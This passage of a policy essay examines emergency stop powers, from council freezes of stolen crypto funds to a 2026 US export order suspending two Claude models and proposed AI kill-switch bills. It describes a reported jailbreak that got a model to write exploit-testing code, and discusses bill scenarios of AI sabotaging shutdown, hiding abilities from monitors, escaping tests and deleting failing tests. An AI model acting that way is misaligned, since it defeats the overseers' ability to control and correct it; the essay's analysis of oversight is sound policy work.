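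In May 2025, thieves stole $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Before any vote, Sui's validators, who run the computers that approve its transactions, froze $162 million by refusing to process transfers from two addresses. Cetus then asked the community to approve a software change to recover the money, and 90.9% of the voting stake supported it. The Sui Foundation abstained to stay neutral. The money went to an account that required four of six signatures from Cetus, the foundation and a security firm.

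The vote gave the recovery a clear mandate, but the validators decided on the freeze themselves, so Elem and Talmon treat the case as a hybrid. They also describe a dispute in which the exchange Bybit accused VeChain, another blockchain, of having a hidden power to freeze funds. VeChain replied that its community had voted in 2019 for a list of blocked addresses, which the validators enforced. The technical effect may be the same in both descriptions, but the holders' authority is very different.

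### Two freezes by Arbitrum's council in 2026

On 18 April 2026, thieves took $292 million from Kelp DAO, a service that issues tokens backed by ether. Late on 20 April, Arbitrum's council froze 30,766 ether from the theft, worth about $71 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council changed a program on Ethereum so that it could send a transaction as if it were the thief. In the same step, it moved the ether to a holding address and restored the original program. Releasing the ether would need a further decision by Arbitrum's DAO.

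Members on the DAO's forum mostly welcomed the result but worried about the method. One pointed out that the council had demonstrated a general power to impersonate any address. Others asked when the council could use it, who could request it and why nobody had published criteria. The constitution's example of an emergency is a critical flaw that could compromise an Arbitrum network, but this theft exploited Kelp DAO's bridge, a program that carries tokens between blockchains. The council can answer that this is an example rather than a limit, but then the nine signers decide how far their own power extends.

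It was also unclear how much the decision depended on outsiders. Arbitrum said the council had acted with "input from law enforcement as to the exploiter's identity", according to ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026). Arbitrum contributors prepared the transaction, and the council verified it before signing. At least nine people approved the freeze, but if the police had named the wrong person, all of them could have made the same mistake.

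On 1 May, families with unpaid judgments against North Korea obtained a court order preventing the DAO from moving the ether, which they claimed on the theory that North Korean hackers had stolen it. ForkLog reports that the lawsuit treated the DAO as a general partnership, a form of business in which members can be personally liable for debts. The risk of liability could make many members cautious at once. *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*, by yyctrader, reports that the judge later allowed members to vote on sending the ether to Aave LLC, a company helping with the recovery, but that the restraint would still apply to the ether after the transfer.

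The council used the same technique six months later. On 29 October, thieves took about $6.36 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) reports that the next day the council moved 8,425 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens, together worth about $30 million, out of the thieves' control. The stolen Arbitrum tokens carried votes equal to about half the minimum turnout for changing the constitution. Brooks's *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (2026) reports that the recovery renewed the dispute about the council's power.

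In the same theft, companies that could freeze funds on their own acted faster than Arbitrum's council. Tether, which issues a digital dollar, froze $971 million within 37 minutes of the main theft, and its competitor Circle froze $823 million three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). The thieves still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to freeze them. The companies could use an existing blocking function, while Arbitrum's council had to change its software first, so the number of signatures explains only part of the difference in speed.

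### How concentrated the powers are

Elem and Talmon examined 52 interventions for which they could verify who acted and when, including responses to thefts and other emergencies. They distinguish fixed sets of keyholders, councils with delegated powers, and votes of the whole community.

| Who decided | Cases | Typical time to contain the problem | Average containment success |
|---|---|---|---|
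| Fixed keyholders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38% |
| Delegated council | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54% |
| Community vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 88% |

Small groups of keyholders therefore made nearly three quarters of these interventions. The paper also cites a scan of 166 blockchains, which found that 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could add that ability with fairly small changes.

The success rates do not prove that votes work best. In two of the five cases decided by vote, someone else had already frozen the money, and the community decided how to recover it. Elem and Talmon consider delegated councils the best compromise, but nine cases are too few to establish this, and councils may have handled easier incidents. The difference in speed is more convincing because people need time to contact one another and agree. A vote can contain a theft only if the money stays where it is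 for days.

Elections do not necessarily spread power widely either. Optimism acknowledges that relatively few delegates hold a large share of the votes delegated by other members, and those votes also elect its council. In 2026 Scroll, another network, proposed dissolving its security council to save money and handing control to a multisig of its own within about ten days. Members replying to Scroll's *Governance Update* asked who would sign, how many signatures would be needed and why there was no formal vote. The public can learn little from a signature threshold unless it also knows who the holders are and who can replace them.

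Several signers may also share one technical weakness. In October 2024, thieves took about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a lending service, by compromising the hardware devices that held its signers' keys. A separate council paused the service on three blockchains within two hours. Requiring several signatures gave no protection once the thieves controlled the signers' devices, but the council could still act because its power did not depend on the same keys.

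### Who may restart the system

A serious warning can justify a pause, but a restart also needs an explanation of the fault. If OpenAI had needed a second person's approval to restart its tests on 7 July 2026, that person could at least have asked for an explanation.

In a discussion titled *Should pause actions on a smart contract only require a single signature?*, a participant suggested letting one person pause the contract but requiring at least two to agree to resume it. This protects against a hasty restart, but a high restart threshold lets a few people keep a system off. If restarting needs four votes out of five, any two holders can block it indefinitely, even if stopping the system took three votes. A city worried about wrongful stops therefore has to consider how many votes it takes to keep its program off as carefully as how many it takes to stop it.

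An automatic restart prevents this kind of blockade. Optimism's withdrawals resume when a pause expires, unless the council renews it. That suits a precaution taken on weak evidence, but it would be dangerous if the fault remained. Arbitrum instead lets its members decide whether to release frozen money. Their vote on returning the Binance money reached the required turnout only in December, more than a month after the freeze, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). A hospital whose software is off cannot wait that long, though an owner who will eventually get the money back may be able to.

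For the permit program, the city could let any one of five holders pause it for a day and require three votes to extend the pause. Before a restart, an engineer who does not report to the mayor would have to explain the fault and test the repair, and two holders who had not ordered the pause would have to approve. If they refused, they would have to publish their reasons within a week, and a builder could ask a judge to overrule them. If the day ended without three votes and the fault was still unexplained, the program could resume only for simple applications, such as replacement windows, and clerks would decide the rest, including any that involved a basement.

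## Judging a stop order: the suspension of two Claude models in June 2026

In June 2026, an order that needed only one cabinet secretary's signature cut off all users' access to two of the world's most capable AI models. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later told a House committee that no other department had reviewed the order or was required to.

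Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted defenders. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with smaller AI systems, called classifiers, which block requests that look like hacking. Security researchers call a technique for getting past such safeguards a jailbreak.

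### From launch to shutdown

Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found what they considered a jailbreak of Fable 5 and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

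The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor and kept the models running.

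Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report of a call that evening in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the order meant "we can't have the model out", and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had withdrawn both models from everyone.

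### What the letter ordered

Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it. He did not say why the requirement was necessary, according to Bloomberg's report on the letter, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models.

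Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Most export controls instead apply to a published list of goods and technologies. The letter's requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. The Commerce Department has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

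The letter cited two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, in title 50 of the US Code, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

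Neither provision fits the order well. The first concerns particular countries, but the order treated Canadians the same as Russians. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreigner. The second provision is in a section of the law that also prescribes an interagency and public notice process, and two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

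### Whether using a model counts as an export

An ordinary export involves sending technology abroad, but under US law a company can also export without anything crossing the border. If it releases controlled technology or source code to a Canadian in Boston, the law regards this as an export to Canada, known as a deemed export. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

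Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the model's weights fit these export rules best because they are the technology itself. If the weights are controlled, letting a Canadian engineer work with them at Anthropic's offices is probably a deemed export. But a Canadian customer, whether in Boston or Toronto, sends questions to Anthropic's servers and gets answers, and never receives the weights. The order could lawfully apply to customers only if giving them answers counts as exporting or releasing the model.

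BIS's past statements suggest that it lacks the power to control remote access. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In 2016 it added that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. The House of Representatives seems to have agreed, because in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS that power.

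The government has two possible replies. One relies on distillation, in which somebody asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese companies do this, so access to the answers may eventually give away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the regulations already reject similar reasoning for ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but giving a foreigner that version is not a deemed export.

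Rozenshtein raises the other reply, that some answers could themselves be controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use hacking tools that the regulations cover. This is closer to the danger that officials described. But Lutnick's letter controlled the models as a whole, including their harmless answers. On this theory, a ban that broad would make sense only if Fable's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which is what the two sides disagreed about.

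### What Amazon's researchers found

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. By her account, the researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added new code with flaws they had planted, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security problems. Fable refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. After several manual steps, they had scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work.

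Anthropic's first account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), mentioned only minor flaws that were already known. Its later account added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit.

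David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, described a much more serious problem. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak that made a "cyber weapon" usable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after Anthropic refused. Another source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that "this would have never happened" if Anthropic had paused access.

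The government's case does not depend on whether rival models could repeat the demonstration, because a technique that unlocked routine work one day might have unlocked Mythos-level attacks on another, and no rival model had such abilities behind its safeguards. Thezvi suggests testing this with real software that has an unrepaired flaw that Mythos can exploit and the rival models cannot, to see whether somebody using the "fix this code" technique on Fable can exploit it. Lutnick's letter did not include the result of any such test.

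Anthropic chose Moussouris, and she signed an open letter against the controls, so she is not a neutral witness. But her description is specific, and thezvi had seen nobody dispute it. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's own testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. When a congresswoman asked Kessler who had assessed the risk, he named the same centre. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic's account of how serious the demonstration was, but does not establish how much further the technique could have gone.

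### The lawsuit and the lifting of the order

Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated. Its technical staff were in Washington by Sunday and met Commerce Department officials on Monday, but by Tuesday the talks had ended with the controls still in place. Anthropic did not sue. Thezvi thought the company would probably win if a judge considered the substance of the case, but that a lawsuit could end the chance of a settlement.

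On 23 June one of its customers, the American legal software company Legion LegalTech, sued instead. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion had lost Fable because some of its developers live in Canada. It argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers and asked a federal court to cancel the order. Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, so no court decided whether using a model is an export. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of its lawyers warns that every company building on American AI faces the same threat until lawmakers set clear rules.

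Lutnick lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable remained suspended. On 30 June he removed the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day.

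Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, sets out the terms. Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious uses of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The Commerce Department can restore the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often. If Moussouris is right about the technique, much of what the classifier blocks is defensive work too.

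### Trigger, evidence and proportion

No published rule said what would trigger the order, and officials gave different reasons for it. Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. Another official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own computer systems, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Anthropic could meet the first condition itself but could do little about the second. The House members asked Lutnick for his criteria for lifting the order, which he should have stated on the first day.

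The jailbreak may also have been only the last of several worries. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of those added was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off the company's access when the government asked.

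Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, which he did not describe. Officials have a good reason not to publish a working attack, but that is not a reason to withhold it from the developer, who has to repair the flaw and may be able to show that the alarm is false.

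Whether the order was proportionate depends on *L*, which in the earlier rule for stopping a system counts only the loss that the stop would avert. *L* was close to zero if attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5, but it could have been enormous if the technique opened the way to Mythos-level attacks on banks or power grids. On Friday afternoon, officials had a warning from a company that had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and so had reason not to damage it carelessly. On that evidence, a pause of a day or two while experts repeated the test would have been reasonable. Anthropic could have offered such a pause. Even thezvi, who thought the government's case was nonsense, believed that Anthropic should have taken Fable down and argued afterwards.

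The evidence gives much weaker support for a stop of 18 days. Experts could have repeated the Amazon exercise within days, as Anthropic did. The order could also have been narrower, since Amazon had reported a bypass of Fable and not of Mythos. Officials could reply that Mythos was more dangerous in foreign hands because it had fewer safeguards, but the exemption of 26 June restored Mythos to vetted organisations and let their foreign employees use it. Lutnick could have written the same exemption into his first letter, at least for American companies that already had access.

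### Equal treatment, notice and review

The government reportedly planned no similar controls on other models. An official told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar set by Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. The distinction is defensible if it applies to every developer, but nobody outside the government could check where the bar was.

OpenAI's experience is some evidence of a wider policy. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. But OpenAI could plan for this before its launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers were already using.

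Anthropic got much less notice. Even by the administration's account, its first request came less than a day before the letter. Anthropic had told the government several times that it would release Fable on 9 June, and officials did not object, according to a source close to the company. It had also spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute. A real emergency can justify such short notice, but customers whose work depended on the models had no warning.

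The order had no expiry date, and Lutnick, who imposed it, also decided when to end it. Clinton Rossiter warned against this combination in emergency powers. No committee had to confirm the order, and Lutnick did not have to renew it by any deadline, so he never had to defend it before anyone who could overrule him. The only court case began on the eleventh day. The stop was short, but Anthropic's commitments on future models outlast it. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they bypass the official route. That route, which President Trump created by executive order on 2 June, is supposed to be voluntary. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concludes that the government had in effect created a licensing system, but without agreed thresholds or formal tests.

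### What is known about motive

The administration and Anthropic were already fighting over the Pentagon's use of Claude. In October 2025, Sacks had accused the company of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. The public record supports the report that Lutnick intended a complete shutdown, since before he sent the letter, officials had pressed Anthropic to withdraw the model altogether.

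Officials may have issued the order to punish Anthropic, but this is only a suspicion. It is reasonable given the history, and hard to dispel because the evidence is secret. But the first warning came from Amazon, OpenAI accepted restrictions soon afterwards, and Lutnick lifted the order once Anthropic had changed its safeguards. Officials who wanted to punish the company would have had little reason to settle so quickly, unless they aimed to make it more obedient. A wish to punish can also coexist with real concern about risk, because officials who distrust a company may sincerely judge its risks more harshly.

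### Defenders and customers abroad

Many of the people who lost access to the models were trying to prevent cyberattacks, while attackers could still use other models. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for British people and companies, and the administration refused. A US official called the idea of exempting any country "completely illogical". The order also worked against the administration's programme to sell complete American AI systems to friendly countries, as Axios pointed out in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026).

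Some customers began looking for other suppliers within days. The security expert Alex Stamos, who wrote the open letter, told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with non-American suppliers and installing open-weight models. His account is anecdotal, and he opposed the order. But William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, describes the same pattern in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. When Washington restricted night vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption too tightly, foreign buyers turned to other suppliers or developed their own technology, even if the alternatives were worse at first. He also warns that loose controls let rivals obtain American technology, and sees no level of control that avoids both problems.

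The most capable open-weight models at the time were Chinese, as Fortune (2026) reported. A company that runs one on its own computers sends no data to China and is safer from a wrongful American stop order, but a justified order will not stop it from using the model either.

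## Writing a legal power to stop AI systems

The Commerce Department used export law in June 2026 because Congress had never passed a law for stopping a dangerous AI system. On 23 July, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed one. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require large developers to keep the ability to stop their own systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to stop those systems.

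Its closest rival is the FRONTIER Act, which Congressman Jay Obernolte and Congresswoman Lori Trahan introduced in the same month. That bill would also let the Commerce Secretary stop a model, but with tighter limits, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The two bills differ on nearly every point of definition and scope, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that such disagreements can look small and still block legislation.

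### Which developers the law covers

The AI Kill Switch Act covers a company that runs a large AI system, offers it to others through an API or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system counts as large if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt. The Homeland Security Secretary would revise these definitions every year through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

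The revenue test may miss new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025. If the test applies to each system separately, the Act could not have covered Fable before 2027. A court might instead count revenue from all of a company's large systems, but the Act should specify which revenue counts. On either reading, the Act would not cover a laboratory that has released nothing, however capable its model, and it probably would not cover a developer that only publishes weights for download.

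The price test has a different weakness. Suppose a rented chip performs 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> useful operations an hour and costs $2 an hour. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations then takes about 67 million chip-hours and costs $133 million, so the Act covers the model. If the rent falls to $1, the same run costs $67 million and the Act no longer covers the model, although it is just as dangerous.

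The FRONTIER Act avoids this by covering any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including models the developer uses only internally. But better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and the bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. A drafter could add a test of what the model can do, such as whether it can break into well-defended computers, as long as someone independent runs the test.

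### What counts as an incident

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary can issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

1. sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
2. conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
3. concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
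4. a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only the second kind requires harm, but all four must already have happened. In the Office of Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the power more broadly, saying it covers a system that "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill's text mentions credible risk only where it lists the controls developers may have to build. The FRONTIER Act does allow an order before the harm occurs, if a model presents a "present or impending" risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from specified causes such as a cyberattack or an escape from control.

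Lieu's office presents the AI Kill Switch Act as an answer to both the June order and the Hugging Face break-in, but neither event fits the bill's text well. In the June case, researchers had persuaded Fable to do work that its safeguards should have blocked. Nobody had died, and the model had not resisted a shutdown.

The Hugging Face break-in began during a hacking test, and the Act excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming must take place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped. But the Act does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that its test was still running. Limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment would close this gap.

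### How far "loss of control" stretches

A loss-of-control scenario occurs when a system pursues a goal not "intended by the developer or operator". The Act gives four examples: disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions or operational rules without permission, subverting a monitor, and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights. The Act introduces these examples with "including", so other cases count too.

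Suppose a customer tells a coding agent to repair a program until it passes its tests, and the agent deletes the failing test. The agent has pursued a goal that nobody intended, so read literally, the definition makes this a covered incident, even though the customer restores the test in a minute and nobody is harmed. If this happened once in a million sessions and the developer ran 50 million sessions a day, the developer would have to report 50 incidents a day.

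The phrase "developer or operator" is also ambiguous. If it is enough that one of them did not intend the goal, a model that obeys a criminal customer is out of control, because its developer never intended the crime. That reading might cover the June jailbreak, but requiring that neither of them intended the goal would exclude it.

If "incident" is read broadly, the secretary could find one at almost any large developer on almost any day. Orders would have to be proportionate, which would limit what the secretary could do to a company but not which company the secretary chose. A narrower definition of "incident" would require serious harm, an imminent danger of it, or a failed attempt to stop the system.

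### Who gives the order and what it can require

The secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but need not follow their advice. The president can dismiss all three, so the consultation adds expertise but not independence. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* says "the catch" is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. Under the FRONTIER Act, federally licensed outside auditors would assess the largest developers and have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Each developer would choose and presumably pay its own auditor, which weakens that check.

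The AI Kill Switch Act favours graduated measures. The secretary must consider requiring developers to be able to slow a system, disable one of its abilities, suspend it, or move its work to a backup or an earlier version. An order can include any measure proportionate to the incident. The secretary must consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but the bill does not repeat this duty for orders. This omission matters to customers. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises their continuity as a concern.

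The bill requires developers to maintain a switch but not to test it, and CISA's standards for shutdowns would be voluntary. Under the bill, a violation caused by a "technical defect" would not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch fails in an emergency because of a software bug might therefore pay no penalty.

### From the order to the court

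Suppose a developer learns of an incident on Friday 26 February 2027, and the secretary orders a shutdown the following Monday at noon.

| Date | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| 26 February | The developer has 15 days to report the incident |
| 1 March, noon | The order takes effect; the developer must preserve the weights and records, tell users where practicable and confirm that it has complied |
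| 3 March, noon | Last chance to ask the secretary to reconsider; asking does not suspend the order |
| 8 March, noon | The secretary's deadline to answer; silence counts as refusal |
| 13 March | The incident report is due |
| 30 April | Last day to ask the federal appeals court in Washington for review |
| No date | The court's decision, the report to Congress and the end of the order |

The 15-day reporting deadline is too long for a power meant for emergencies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed three days. *California SB 53* (2025), which is already in force, also allows 15 days in ordinary cases, but only 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

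Treating silence as refusal helps the developer in one way, because the secretary cannot block a lawsuit by never answering. But the developer may then go to court without having seen any reasons, since the bill does not require written reasons in the order either. The developer could skip the petition and sue on the first day. If it petitions first, a court may decline to hear the case until the secretary has answered or the five days have passed.

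The appeals court could suspend the order while it considers the case, but the bill sets no deadline for doing so. In the wind farm cases of December 2025, the first injunction took three weeks. At that pace, a developer that sued on 8 March would resume operating on 29 March, after a four-week shutdown.

The bill gives only the developer a right to this review. In June, the one company that went to court was a customer.

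### An order without an end date

The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for an order and does not say what a developer must do to have one lifted. The right to ask for reconsideration ends after 48 hours, long before most developers could repair a serious fault. A developer that finishes its repair on 20 March can write to the secretary, but the bill does not require the secretary to reply. After 30 April, the developer also loses the right to judicial review, even if the danger has passed.

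The secretary must report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline, so the report could come after the order has put the developer out of business.

The FRONTIER Act handles all of this better. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Commerce Secretary can renew a final order only after making a new finding. Each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must lift it once the developer meets those conditions or the risk passes. The secretary must justify the order at an expedited hearing, and Congress receives every order. But 45 days is a long time for an order to rest on a preliminary finding, and nobody outside the executive branch has to confirm either kind of order.

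The FRONTIER Act would also be the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such clause, so the Commerce Department could still send a letter under export law and avoid the new limits. Officials could get around even the FRONTIER clause by giving a different reason for the restriction, such as foreign espionage.

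### Compensation, fines and secrecy

The AI Kill Switch Act does not provide compensation for developers, and the summary of the FRONTIER Act does not mention any. A developer has a weak claim to payment when its own system caused the danger, and an official who expects a large bill may hesitate too long. But if the government never pays, a wrongful stop costs the official's department nothing. The government could deal with most of this problem by paying only when a court finds that the evidence did not justify the order, and a cap could limit the bill.

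A developer that disobeys an order under the AI Kill Switch Act faces a fine of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance to be heard. Other violations cost up to $2 million a day. The larger fine comes to at most $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earns more than that from a system would lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay for refusing. The secretary can also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which is the stronger threat to a company of that size. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine is only $10 million per violation per day, but wilful violations are crimes.

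The AI Kill Switch Act exempts non-public information that developers submit under it from federal, state and local disclosure laws. This encourages candid reports and keeps criminals from learning about attacks that work. It also hides the evidence outsiders would need to compare the company the secretary stopped with those the secretary left alone, and the bill does not require the secretary to publish orders. A committee of legislators with access to the full file, like the one in Canada's emergency law, could make that comparison without publishing the details.

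### Where the other proposals stand

PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists H.R. 9917 as in committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in 2026, according to the Office of Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Bills that this Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

In the Senate, Republican John Kennedy planned to introduce his own kill switch bill on 16 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that it was one of three AI bills with no timetable for a vote. Kennedy tried to speed it up, but the Senate blocked the attempt, according to Mark (2026) in *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*. Senators from both parties were also negotiating a broader law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*,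 describes a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Those talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

Three members of the House published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. The outline promises "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers, along with due process, and the bill would let states adopt stricter rules. The sponsors are still seeking advice on the text, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Sara Jacobs, 2026).

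In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. On 18 November 2026, however, his administration recommended that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and that developers have verified procedures for carrying one out. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also proposes a power to cap the use of AI to design its successors. These are recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would probably have to sign any resulting law.

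Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission must normally hear the provider first, but can act sooner in urgent cases. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. These powers concern the European market, so they would do little about an unreleased model that escaped from a laboratory in California.

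In Britain, supporters sought a power to stop AI systems through an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In September, the government rejected calls for a kill switch. A British switch could stop copies of superintelligences built in the United States from running in British data centres. Hale quotes the objection that such systems would steamroll Britain anyway, which is a reason not to rely on a British switch alone.

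| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Stop power |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Homeland Security Secretary, with no time limit |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | Commerce Secretary, for 45 or 90 days at a time |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline only | Emergency authority over dangerous models |
| Kennedy's bill | Fast passage blocked in the Senate | Developers must install an emergency switch |
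| California | Recommendations only | State can order an immediate shutdown |
| EU AI Act | In force | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
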